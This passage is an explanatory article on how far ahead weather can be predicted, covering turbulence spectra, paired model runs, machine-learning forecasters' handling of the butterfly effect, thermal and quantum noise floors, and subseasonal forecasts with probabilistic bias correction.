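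The estimate is rough, but changing the assumptions does not change it much. A dissipation rate ten times smaller raises the total to about 16 hours. If an error needed three turnover times at each step, the total would be about 22 hours. A quantum computer that stored the atmosphere down to its smallest swirls would gain only these few hours, and only if somebody had also measured the swirls.

The result depends on how the wind's energy is divided among swirls of different sizes. The *energy spectrum* gives the energy at each wavenumber k, with larger k for smaller swirls. If the energy falls off as k^(−p), the turnover time varies as k^((p−3)/2). The calculation above uses p = 5/3. For p = 2.5, each halving of swirl size multiplies the turnover time by 0.84, and the total is more than six times the first term, compared with 2.7 times for p = 5/3. For p = 3, swirls of all sizes have the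 same turnover time. Each halving then adds as much time to the forecast as the one before, so the sum grows without limit and better measurements can extend the forecast indefinitely.

The real atmosphere has both kinds of spectrum. Observations show a slope of −3 for motions larger than about 400 km and −5/3 for smaller ones (Selz and Craig, 2026, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*). The sum of turnover times converges because the shallower slope applies to the smaller motions. Extending the sum up to 400 km, where a swirl takes about 32 hours to turn over, gives a total of 3.7 days. Swirls of 10 km and below contribute less than a tenth of that.

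The mixed spectrum also exposes the main weakness of Lorenz's 1969 calculation. The "primary objection" reported in the summary of *A generalization of Lorenz's model* is that Lorenz emphasized results for a −5/3 spectrum at the scale of whole weather systems, where theory and observation favour −3.

*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* finds a finite limit to predictability for a flow with a −5/3 spectrum and no limit for a two-dimensional flow with a −3 spectrum, consistent with the sum above.

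Forecast errors can also start at large scales. Durran and Gingrich (2014), in a paper subtitled "Why butterflies are not of practical importance", compared a turbulence model with ensemble forecasts of two winter storms. The largest initial errors in those ensembles were at the longest wavelengths. Durran and Gingrich concluded that errors in the large-scale flow may often limit forecasts of smaller weather features, even if the smallest swirls contribute no error. Their conclusion applies to current forecasts, and what would happen if meteorologists removed the large-scale errors remains an open question.

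### Where the figure of two weeks came from

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, or 2.8 doublings. By the horizon formula, two weeks is therefore the limit for a forecaster whose initial error is a seventh of its final size. Better measurements could extend the forecast, so this reasoning does not establish an absolute limit of the kind Lorenz proposed.

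Many scientists nevertheless credit Lorenz with the two-week figure. In Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit*, the atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel says that "Edward Lorenz proved that one cannot predict the weather beyond some time horizon", and that a horizon of around two weeks is remarkably close to Lorenz's estimate. Selz and Craig write that in Lorenz's 1969 model, even the largest scales became unpredictable after about two weeks.

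Bo-Wen Shen, Roger Pielke and colleagues dispute this account. As Vonich and Hakim summarise the criticism, the 1969 model illustrates chaos well but cannot establish how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted, because it leaves out friction and the *baroclinic* processes by which storms draw energy from the temperature contrast between warm and cold air. Lorenz later acknowledged the problem. Lorenz (1975) had already written that the theory guaranteeing the decay of predictability does not give the rate of decay, and that the first ideas about the rate came from very simple numerical models.

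Shen and colleagues have a good case about the history, since "proved" is too strong for a proposal that Lorenz based on a simplified model. The figure could still be about right, and later researchers have tested it with models that include the processes his left out.

### Paired simulations

Researchers usually estimate this limit by running a weather model twice from almost identical initial conditions, treating one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast, and measuring how long the two stay similar. Both runs use the same equations, so the forecast has no model error. The result shows how predictable the model's atmosphere is, and it applies to the real atmosphere only if errors grow realistically in the model.

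In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues combined ensemble experiments at ECMWF, on a 9 km grid, with paired runs of a new American global model on a 3 km grid, fine enough to represent large thunderstorms directly. According to Vonich and Hakim, they found that cutting the initial error of current forecasts by a factor of ten would extend skilful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. After Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh criticised the study, Sun, Zhang and colleagues restated the result in their *Reply* (2020) as a gain of at most five days for single forecasts.

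Falko Judt and Tobias Selz obtained somewhat longer limits from paired runs of other models that represent storms directly. Vonich and Hakim report that the errors in those runs levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Selz and Craig provide the most detailed picture of how the errors grow. They ran five simulations with ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, starting on 26 June 2021, when strong storms were active over North America. The initial conditions differed by only a thousandth of the uncertainty in ECMWF's estimates. They measured the error by the *difference kinetic energy*, the variance of the wind across the simulations.

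On a 2.5 km grid, this energy grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, doubling every 43 minutes on average. It grew mainly where rain was falling. The growth then slowed, and after two days the energy was doubling about once a day.

Selz and Craig explain the change with three stages that earlier researchers had identified. Rising air and the heat from condensing water first amplify tiny differences inside storms, until after 6 to 12 hours the clouds in one simulation are unrelated to those in another. Gravity waves and the air flowing out of the storm tops then carry the differences into the surrounding atmosphere. Finally, the differences grow within the large weather systems until they affect the whole planet. The errors in present forecasts start at the last stage because they are already large.

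Making the wind error a thousand times smaller cuts its energy by a factor of a million. If that energy doubled once a day, the forecast would extend by about 20 days. But in the ICON simulation, the error energy grew 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, which leaves only a factor of ten from the original reduction.

Selz and Craig looked for a limit by running coarser versions of ICON, with grids of 20 to 80 km, for 45 days from initial errors of ten different sizes. They counted a forecast as lost once the difference energy reached a quarter of its final level. As they reduced the initial error to about a tenth of its present size, the horizon lengthened steadily, as the horizon formula predicts for a fixed growth rate. Further reductions added less and less time, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

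The threshold is arbitrary, and a looser one would give a longer horizon. The 2.5 km version also needed too much computing power for these long runs, so the experiment relied on models that approximate storms with a formula. But every version of ICON showed a limit, and estimates from other physics-based models are within several days of it.

### A machine-learning model that reached four weeks

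Vonich and Hakim instead asked whether a model could follow the real weather for much longer than two weeks if it started from the right initial condition. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network for weather forecasting that was trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather.

A neural network lets researchers calculate how a small change in each input would alter the forecast's error. Vonich and Hakim started from the ERA5 state, made a two-day forecast, compared it with what had happened, and adjusted the initial condition to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast. The final adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

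They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The adjustments cut the error at day ten by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the adjustment to 32 days with more precise arithmetic. They scored these runs with the *anomaly correlation*, which compares the predicted and actual departures from climatology and equals 1 when the two patterns match perfectly. Forecasters commonly treat 0.6 as the lowest useful value. The forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and kept a statistically significant advantage until day 33.

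Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the very weather being forecast. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that some initial conditions give skilful forecasts this far ahead, which they argue should be impossible on the standard view. They suggest that fast-growing errors in small motions may have little effect on large ones, in which case the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for at least a month.

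This is a form of shadowing, with the real weather in place of an exact mathematical trajectory, and it has the same weakness, that the simulation need not start from the true state of the atmosphere. The adjustments may instead compensate for GraphCast's own faults. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted initial conditions to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model with a different design. At day four the adjustments had reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, its largest improvement. Some of the gap may be due to Pangu-Weather's finer grid and its use of less of the adjusted data, rather than to faults in GraphCast.

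Vonich and Hakim (2026) then tested their interpretation in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the initial conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 starting dates. A correction with 90,112 adjustable numbers, compared with the model's 36.7 million, cut the error at day ten by 86%. Over all ten days, adjusting the model reduced the error by 76%, adjusting the initial conditions by 79%, and adjusting both by 80%. Because the two adjustments work about equally well, we cannot tell from the improvement whether the model or the initial conditions were wrong.

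Vonich and Hakim also tried accepting a change to the initial condition only when it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The gain from the initial conditions alone then fell from 79% to 31% in GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather. Much of the original improvement was therefore specific to GraphCast. A model with a separate correction for every day reduced the error most, by 87%, but a model with that much freedom can easily fit one stretch of weather without learning anything general. They write that this "raises uncertainty about our earlier interpretation" of the 30-day result as evidence for a longer natural limit.

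### Do these models have a butterfly effect?

A second reason for caution is that tiny errors do not grow in machine-learning models as they do in physics-based models. Selz and Craig first saw this in Pangu-Weather in 2023. For their 2026 paper, they tested six machine-learning models with the same tiny differences they had used in ICON, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way.

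In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, errors grew at the same modest rate however small they were at the start, which would mean that forecasts have no limit. Errors grew quickly at first in some other models, including GraphCast, which appeared to have a limit of 15 days, but this fast growth came from numerical noise spread across the map, unrelated to rain. It disappeared when Selz and Craig moved two of the models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, from graphics processors to ordinary ones.

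Newer models that produce whole ensembles do somewhat better. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined 50 forecasts from each of four such models, including ECMWF's AIFS ensemble. In all four, the largest differences between forecasts moved from small to large scales over time, as they should. But the models did not reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales well. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM's ensemble version, which began with unusually small differences at scales of about 400 km that should have grown quickly but did not. The other three were a weaker test because their differences at that scale were already about as large as they could get at the start.

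Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the missing effect to the models' training data, because weather archives leave out small and fast motions. They tested this with another of Lorenz's toy systems, which has 8 slow variables for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale motions. A network trained on all the variables at short intervals showed a butterfly-like effect, but a network with the same design trained on only the slow variables, at longer intervals, did not. The second network's large-scale errors grew with a Lyapunov exponent about eight times smaller, and its forecasts were about seven times more accurate.

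Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has versions with time steps from one hour to 24 hours. The 24-hour version showed no butterfly effect and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version amplified tiny errors in a way much closer to ICON's, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. Their explanation is that a model trained on coarse data learns the average influence of small motions on large ones without inheriting the errors that small motions create.

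The same models can also run backwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct earlier weather from later weather, and it remained skilful 6.5 days into the past. Physical equations cannot do this in practice, because running friction in reverse makes small errors grow rapidly. These networks evidently learn a smoother, more reversible system than the real atmosphere.

This makes Vonich and Hakim's result harder to interpret. GraphCast may be able to follow the weather for a month because the atmosphere's large patterns are that predictable, or because the model lacks the fast growth of small errors that would otherwise end the forecast. Against the second explanation, Vonich and Hakim point out that their simulations matched the real weather, not just another run of the same model. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question, and their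 evidence is currently stronger, because in ICON the fast growth appears at every resolution and in the places where storms make it likely. Starting a physics-based model from Vonich and Hakim's adjusted initial conditions would be a more decisive test, and they propose such tests in their paper.

### How much room is left

Machine learning has improved forecasts, but they are still far short of most estimates of the limit. *GraphCast* (2022) reported that its model, which produces a ten-day forecast in less than a minute, did better than the best operational single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. In tests by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the 24-hour Pangu-Weather model and a similar network of their own stayed above an anomaly correlation of 0.6 for 9.3 and 9.1 days respectively. These scores are for the pressure pattern about 5.5 km above the ground, which is easier to predict than rain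 in a particular town.

| Source | What it measures | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Hassanzadeh and colleagues | Useful skill of two machine-learning models | 9.1–9.3 |
| Selz and Craig | Limit in a physics-based model, as initial errors shrink | 12–13 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Skill in the middle latitudes with initial errors ten times smaller | About 15 |
| Judt; Selz | Errors level off in the middle latitudes | 17 |
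| Vonich and Hakim | Useful skill after fitting the initial condition to later weather | 27.5 |

The studies define a lost forecast differently, so subtracting one row from another gives only a rough idea of how much further ahead forecasts could reach. For the middle latitudes, the physics-based estimates suggest another three to eight days. WeatherNation's *Predictability Limit* (2019) similarly put reliable forecasts at nine to ten days, with perhaps four or five more to be gained over the following decades. Palmer notes that the limit averages about two weeks but can be longer or shorter, depending on the state of the atmosphere when the forecast starts.

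Errors in measuring the atmosphere are still so large that the butterfly effect hardly limits forecasts by comparison, as Sidik (2023) explains in *AI meets its match*. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect will become the main limit once the initial error falls to about a tenth of its present size. Until then, each improvement in the initial conditions should still extend forecasts by a worthwhile amount.

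## Would perfect measurements remove the limit?

Forecasts would probably still fail after a few weeks even if instruments perfectly recorded the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity of the air everywhere. Air molecules move randomly, and turbulence probably amplifies that motion until it alters the weather.

### Measuring every cubic kilometre

Palmer puts the typical spacing between atmospheric observations at a few tens of kilometres. Observations this close together determine the large weather patterns well, but at scales of about a kilometre the errors are almost as large as they can be. Reducing those errors requires a much finer observing network.

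The lowest 10 km of the atmosphere holds about three quarters of the air and nearly all of the weather. Its volume is roughly 510 million km² × 10 km, or 5.1 billion km³, so a network with 1 km spacing needs 5.1 billion measuring points. If each point supplies six four-byte numbers (three for the wind, and one each for temperature, pressure and humidity), one snapshot fills about 120 gigabytes, which a laptop could store, but nobody could collect the measurements. Swirls 1 km across turn over in about 36 minutes, so the network would have to take about 40 snapshots a day, or 1.2 trillion numbers. That is about 20,000 times the 60 million usable observations ECMWF has now.

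| Spacing | Measuring points | One snapshot | Forecast time still to gain from smaller swirls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 5 × 10⁹ | 120 gigabytes | 1.6 hours |
| 100 m | 5 × 10¹² | 120 terabytes | 21 minutes |
| 1 m | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 120 million terabytes | 1 minute |
| 1 mm | 5 × 10²⁷ | 10¹⁷ terabytes | Practically none |

The last column comes from the sum of turnover times, using the same dissipation rate as before, 10⁻⁴ m²/s³. One radar or satellite can cover many points, so the world would need fewer instruments than points. But replacing measurements 1 km apart with perfect knowledge of every swirl would extend the forecast by less than two hours.

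### Thermal noise

The wind at a point is the average velocity of the air molecules around it. This average fluctuates because the molecules move at random, an effect called *thermal noise*. In a cube of air 1 mm wide at room temperature, the fluctuations are about 2 micrometres per second, and they are smaller in larger volumes.

The Navier–Stokes equations leave out thermal noise because they treat air as a continuous substance. Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz added it to the equations as a small random force. The molecular motion that causes the noise also causes viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid, so *Dissipation-Range Fluid Turbulence and Thermal Noise* (2021) describes noise and viscosity as inseparable. In *Thermal noise competes with turbulent fluctuations below millimeter scales*, Bandak, Eyink and colleagues (2021) found that the noise is not negligible compared with turbulent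 motion at scales below a millimeter, where viscosity damps the swirls.

In 1979 the mathematical physicist David Ruelle estimated how long the noise takes to disturb the smallest swirls. The noise grows exponentially, by a factor of e in each turnover time of those swirls, which is about (ν/ε)^(1/2), where ν is the viscosity. Near the ground, where the air is very turbulent and ε is about 0.04 m²/s³, this time is 0.02 seconds. The noise starts out about 6,000 times weaker than the smallest swirls, so it takes 8.7 turnover times, or about 0.17 seconds, to become as strong as they are.

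The disturbance then spreads to larger and larger swirls, as Lorenz proposed in 1969. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues measured how fast this happens. They could not simulate the full equations, because the difficulty depends on the *Reynolds number*, which compares a flow's inertia with its viscosity. It is about 200 million in the air near the ground, and the best simulations with thermal noise reach about 500.

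They used a *shell model* instead, a drastic simplification that keeps one complex number for each size of swirl. Each size is half the one before, and each number interacts only with those of the nearest sizes. They ran the model many times from exactly the same starting state and changed only the thermal noise. A swirl size counted as randomised when the variance across the runs reached the average energy at that size. For swirls larger than about 10 cm, this took

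t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3),

or 3.4 turnover times. With their values for air near the ground, the noise randomises 10 cm swirls in about 2 seconds and 1 km swirls in about 17 minutes.

The strength of the noise does not appear in this formula. Bandak and colleagues tried two kinds of noise and got the same large-scale statistics from both. When they switched the noise off, every run gave the same result. With it on, the runs differed by at least 10,000 times more than the noise's direct effect could explain, so the turbulence produced nearly all of the spread.

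If the same law held in the calmer air higher up, for swirls as large as 400 km, errors from molecular noise would reach that size in about four and a half days. This is a loose extrapolation, since the shell model leaves out clouds, the ground and the planet's rotation. It is consistent with a limit of about two weeks, because errors grow more slowly in larger weather systems.

### Randomness that survives the limit

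In ordinary chaos, two states that start closer together are also closer at any given later time, and the later distance goes to zero with the first. Turbulence can break this rule, as two specks of dust in the wind illustrate. When the specks are a distance ℓ apart, swirls of about that size separate them at a speed of roughly (εℓ)^(1/3). Solving dℓ/dt = (εℓ)^(1/3) gives

ℓ^(2/3) = ℓ₀^(2/3) + (2/3) ε^(1/3) t,

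where ℓ₀ is the distance at the start. With ε = 0.04 m²/s³, specks that start 1 mm apart are 1 km apart after 439 seconds. If the law held at all distances, starting them a million times closer together would delay this by only 0.04 seconds. However small ℓ₀ is, the specks separate on almost the same schedule. If ℓ₀ is exactly zero, the equation has two kinds of solution: the specks can stay together forever, or they can separate. Nothing in the equation determines which happens.

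*Spontaneous stochasticity* is randomness that remains when the noise and the viscosity shrink to zero together. For weather, the relevant version involves the whole wind field, not just particles carried by it. In the limit of zero viscosity, the Navier–Stokes equations become the *Euler equations*, and the hypothesis is that one initial wind field then has many possible futures with definite probabilities. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) closely links Lorenz's 1969 idea to this phenomenon.

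Mathematicians have proved it only for much simpler systems. *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (Mailybaev and Moriconi, 2026) describes one, a toy model with an endless ladder of scales, each updated twice as often as the next larger one. Every update mixes in the value from the next smaller scale and then applies a simple chaotic rule. An influence can therefore climb from infinitely small scales to the largest in a finite time, and the same starting values allow infinitely many futures. If one cuts off the ladder at a small scale and adds noise there, the results settle on one probability distribution as the cutoff moves to ever smaller scales, whatever the details of the noise.

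*Wave collapse proliferation as a mechanism for anomalous dissipation and spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) reports only one known rigorous proof for partial differential equations, the class that includes the equations of fluids. That proof concerns a substance, such as a dye, that moves with a flow without affecting it.

The evidence for spontaneous stochasticity in fluids comes from simulations. Besides the shell models, Mailybaev and Moriconi cite two-dimensional flows that start with a sharp jump in wind speed. *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (Ortiz, Campolina and Mailybaev, 2025) reports it in a version of the three-dimensional equations that keeps only a sparse set of wavelengths. For the full three-dimensional equations it remains a conjecture, which Mailybaev and Moriconi call "a research program rather than a settled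 statement".

Palmer connected the question to whether smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth, a famous problem that was unsolved when he wrote. In September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI directing 10,000 AI agents proved that they do not, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). A solution can "blow up", or become singular in a finite time. That proof concerned a fluid driven by an outside force. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists proofs from November that need no such force, for fluids with and without viscosity.

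Blow-up alone does not establish Lorenz's limit. Solutions are unique for as long as they stay smooth, so a smooth initial state can have two futures only after a blow-up. In *Non-uniqueness for the Complex Ginzburg-Landau Equation*, Dahne and Šverák (2026) proved that this happens for a related equation from physics. For the Navier–Stokes equations, mathematicians have shown that some rough initial states have several futures, but the question is open for smooth ones. According to *RG theory of spontaneous stochasticity for Sabra model of turbulence* (2025), even several futures would not be enough to establish the limit, because they need not settle into definite probabilities.

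Forecasters don't need the answer, because real air has some viscosity. At scales smaller than the smallest swirls, errors grow at a fixed rate, so the horizon formula applies and every extra digit in the initial condition extends the forecast. But by Ruelle's estimate, each digit adds only about 0.04 seconds near the ground. Extending the forecast by one day would take about two million extra digits, and thermal noise obscures all but the first few.

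### The uncertainty principle

In classical physics, thermal noise is random only to an observer who does not know the exact position and velocity of every molecule. Laplace's demon, an imagined being that knows them all, could calculate every collision. Quantum mechanics rules this out because no particle has an exact position and an exact velocity at the same time. Heisenberg's *uncertainty principle* sets the minimum product of the two uncertainties at ħ/(2m), where m is the particle's mass and ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

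In AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger uses pinball to show that chaos limits what even a superintelligence could predict. A ball bounces without friction between three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected line, it hits a slightly different part of the curved edge and leaves at a different angle. By the time it reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, or 5. Over 12 bounces, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

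Heninger argues that the uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than this, but this limit is much too high for a heavy ball. Given the uncertainty in both position and velocity, the smallest possible error after a time t is about √(ħt/m), or about 10⁻¹⁷ m for an 80-gram steel ball that takes 0.05 seconds to reach the first disk. Prediction then fails after about 22 bounces instead of 12. Making the initial error ten million times smaller adds only ten predictable bounces, so the argument still holds.

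Solving the quantum equations would not help either. As Heninger explains, the ball's quantum wave spreads at the same rate as the classical error. After a few more bounces, it covers the whole table. A quantum computer that simulated the wave perfectly would still give only the probability of finding the ball in each place. The limit applies to a ball that nobody touches. A player who could measure and nudge the ball after every bounce could keep it in play, much as weather services keep their models close to the real atmosphere by adding new observations.

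Molecules reach the quantum limit much sooner than pinballs because they are so light. A nitrogen molecule in the air around us flies about 70 nanometres between collisions, which takes roughly 0.15 billionths of a second. The same formula gives an error of about 0.6 nanometres at the next collision, more than the width of the molecule. Even the best measurement quantum mechanics allows therefore leaves the outcome of the first collision or two uncertain, so no one could calculate thermal noise in advance.

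### When would these floors matter?

Thermal noise and the uncertainty principle are irrelevant to present forecasts. Errors in the estimated wind are around a metre per second, hundreds of thousands of times larger than the thermal noise in a cubic millimetre of air. Thermal noise would become the main source of error only if a network recorded swirls a few millimetres across, which would take something like 10²⁷ measuring points. The uncertainty principle would matter only if someone tracked each of the atmosphere's roughly 10⁴⁴ molecules.

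The reply is correct, but closing the large gap between present errors and these floors would not make forecasts much longer. Selz and Craig's horizon stopped lengthening while their errors were still far above the thermal noise. The floors matter more in principle, because they rule out any future instrument that could measure the initial condition exactly.

Better instruments can still extend forecasts by the few days that remain below the limit. They may include *quantum sensors*, which use the quantum states of atoms or light to make very precise measurements. Forecasters also need wide coverage, because even a perfect thermometer does not measure the air 20 km away. A quantum sensor would therefore help most if it could observe air that present instruments miss, for example from a satellite. Quantum computers use some of the same physics, but they process data rather than measure the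 atmosphere. A quantum computer would start from the same observations as a supercomputer, so errors in those observations would also affect its forecast.

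## How can forecasts for weeks or months ahead have any skill?

On 29 November 2026, ECMWF started a forecast for Christmas week, more than three weeks away. It showed temperatures about 1°C above normal across much of Europe, with more snow than usual likely only in the far north. Three weeks is beyond most estimates of how far ahead day-to-day weather is predictable, but the forecast did not give the weather for any particular day. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes it as a shift in likelihood relative to climatology. Monthly and seasonal outlooks also give averages over a week or longer, usually as probabilities, and these averages can stay partly predictable after the daily weather has become unpredictable.

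### Predicting a day and predicting the odds

In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) accepted that nobody can predict the daily sequence of weather a season ahead, but asked whether a forecaster could still say that next winter would be colder than normal overall.

Lorenz defined climate as the statistics of many weather states and distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first starts from present conditions and predicts how those statistics will change over time. The second predicts how they would respond to a changed condition, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air, without predicting when any particular weather will occur. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) explains that scientists now distinguish *initial-value predictability*, which comes from knowing the starting state, from *forced predictability*, which comes from outside influences. A daily forecast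 relies on the initial state of the atmosphere, while a seasonal outlook relies mainly on the initial state of the ocean and on how the atmosphere responds to it.

Sea surface temperature changes more slowly than the weather. Suppose the weather above a warm sea differs, on average, from the weather above a cool one. A forecaster who expects the sea to stay warm can then predict the warm-sea average instead of climatology, and will be more accurate in the long run. Lorenz reasoned that this works as far ahead as the sea temperature is predictable.

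For example, suppose a warm sea raises the average temperature of a place by 1°C, while daily temperatures vary around the average with a standard deviation of 5°C. The chance that a given day is warmer than normal rises only from 50% to 58%. Averaging over many days cancels much of the daily variation but keeps the 1°C shift. If the weather changes completely every five days, a month contains six independent spells and a 90-day season contains 18. The chance of an above-normal average is then about 69% for the month and 80% for the season, although the forecaster still cannot tell which days will be warm.

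Lorenz did not expect averages to be predictable indefinitely, because the ocean also changes irregularly. He suggested that yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten. He also warned that the ocean's effect on average weather is hard to measure, because the weather over any one pattern of sea temperature varies far more than the average weather differs between patterns.

### El Niño

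The ocean changes slowly because water stores so much heat. Warming the top 2.5 metres of the sea by one degree takes as much energy as warming the whole column of air above it by the same amount. A layer of unusually warm water 50 metres thick therefore has about 20 times the heat capacity of the air above it, and can influence the weather for months.

El Niño is the best-known example. Winds over the tropical Pacific normally push warm surface water towards Asia. Every few years these winds weaken, the warm water spreads east towards South America, and the heaviest rain moves with it.

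Shukla (1998) argued in *Predictability in the Midst of Chaos* that sea temperature controls the winds and rainfall in parts of the tropics so strongly that they are not sensitive to the atmosphere's initial condition. Two atmospheres that started differently above the same warm water would still develop similar large-scale rainfall. Shukla concluded that this rainfall should be predictable for as long as the ocean temperature is, and that a large El Niño can also affect the circulation outside the tropics. The argument does not apply to individual storms, even in the tropics.

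El Niño itself can be chaotic. *Committor Functions for Climate Phenomena at the Predictability Margin* (2021) examines a simple model in which, from some starting states, nobody could predict whether an El Niño would occur. The probability of an El Niño was still predictable, because it depended only weakly on the starting state. A forecaster with slightly wrong ocean measurements would get nearly the right probability, even though a single simulation from those measurements might be completely wrong.

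### Between two and six weeks

Forecasters call the range from two to six weeks ahead *subseasonal*. ECMWF explains that by then a forecast has lost most of the information in the atmosphere's initial condition, while the influence of the ocean and land is still weak. Much of the remaining skill comes from two large-scale phenomena. The Madden–Julian Oscillation is a region of tropical cloud and rain that travels east around the globe over one to two months. A *sudden stratospheric warming* is a rapid warming high above the pole that can affect surface weather for weeks afterwards.

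ECMWF built AIFS-SUBS, a machine-learning model, for this range. Seventeen days ahead, 45 members of its ensemble predicted the stratospheric warming of 10 November 2026. The model also skilfully forecasts the Madden–Julian Oscillation's clouds about eight days further ahead than ECMWF's physical model does. But strong episodes of either pattern happen only a few times a year, so skill varies greatly from one forecast to another.

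Soil moisture can have a similar effect. Dry ground has less water to evaporate, so more of the sun's energy heats the air. This may have helped forecasts for the summer of 2026, the warmest on record in western Europe. According to ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026), forecasts made up to six weeks ahead correctly predicted a warm, dry season in western and central Europe. As the season went on, the forecasts predicted warmer conditions, possibly because the soil was drying out, though ECMWF has not yet run the experiments that would confirm this.

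The same forecasts were much worse at timing. France had four heatwaves, and forecasts for the second week ahead predicted the timing of the first three but missed the one in August. They also missed the cool break between the heatwaves of May and June. From the third week on, the forecasts gave little guidance about when the heat would come and go.

### Learning a model's usual errors

*Enhancing AI and Dynamical Subseasonal Forecasts with Probabilistic Bias Correction* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2026) presents a method that improves subseasonal forecasts without running a new simulation. The method starts from an existing ensemble and corrects errors that the ensemble's model has made repeatedly.

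They predict average temperature over land, total rain and snow over land, and average air pressure at sea level. Each forecast covers a week, either days 19–25 or days 26–32, on a grid with points 1.5 degrees apart. For each place and time of year, the previous 20 years of observations define five equally likely categories, which for temperature run from the coldest fifth of weeks to the warmest. Climatology gives each category a 20% chance. The ensemble's probability for each category depends on how many of its members fall into it.

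The method corrects these probabilities in two ways and averages the results. The first, Debias++, removes the model's average error for that place and season. Suppose the model has given the coldest category a 30% chance on average, but such weeks have occurred only 20% of the time. If a new forecast gives that category 45%, Debias++ lowers it to 35%. The second, Persistence++, uses linear regression to combine the model's forecast with climatology and recent observed weather, using the weights that would have worked best in the past.

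The method learns these corrections by comparing forecasts for past dates with what happened. ECMWF makes these forecasts by running its current model from starting dates in each of the past 20 years. Guan and colleagues retrained the method for each day, using only data that would have been available on that day.

Weather services already make a simpler correction by comparing each forecast with the model's past range of values. The table shows how much skill the new method added to three kinds of forecast.

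| Forecast corrected | Temperature | Pressure | Rain and snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physical model, after the usual correction (2016–2024) | 26–38% more | 16–33% more | From near zero to positive |
| PoET, a neural network that adjusts ECMWF's ensemble (2024) | 5–7% more | 15–24% more | 70–96% more |
| ECMWF's AI model (2025) | Tripled in week 4 | Doubled in week 4 | Tripled in week 3 |

Without correction, forecasts from ECMWF's physical model did worse than climatology for temperature and pressure. They contained useful information, but the model's systematic errors outweighed it.

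### What "doubled" means

The paper's summary reports that the method doubled the skill of ECMWF's AI model. Skill here means the *ranked probability skill score*. For each boundary k between categories, let F(k) be the forecast probability that the outcome falls below it, and let O(k) be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The error of one forecast is

RPS = Σ (F(k) − O(k))²,

and the skill score compares the total error with that of climatology:

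RPSS = 1 − (total RPS of the forecasts) / (total RPS of climatology).

Climatology scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. Suppose a forecast gives the five categories, from coldest to warmest, chances of 15, 15, 20, 20 and 30%. If the week falls in the warmest category, the forecast's error is 0.85 and climatology's is 1.2. If it falls in the coldest, the forecast's error is 1.55 and climatology's is still 1.2. Shifting the odds therefore improves the score only if the forecaster is right more often than wrong.

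Suppose a model scores 0.03 and doubling its skill gives 0.06. If the probabilities are reliable, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, a score of 0.03 corresponds to typical shifts of about 8 percentage points from climatology, and 0.06 to about 11. For an event with a usual chance of 60%, the original forecast might give 68% and the corrected one 71%. A farmer or an energy company that makes many such decisions can benefit from this, but it would make little difference to someone planning a single outdoor wedding.

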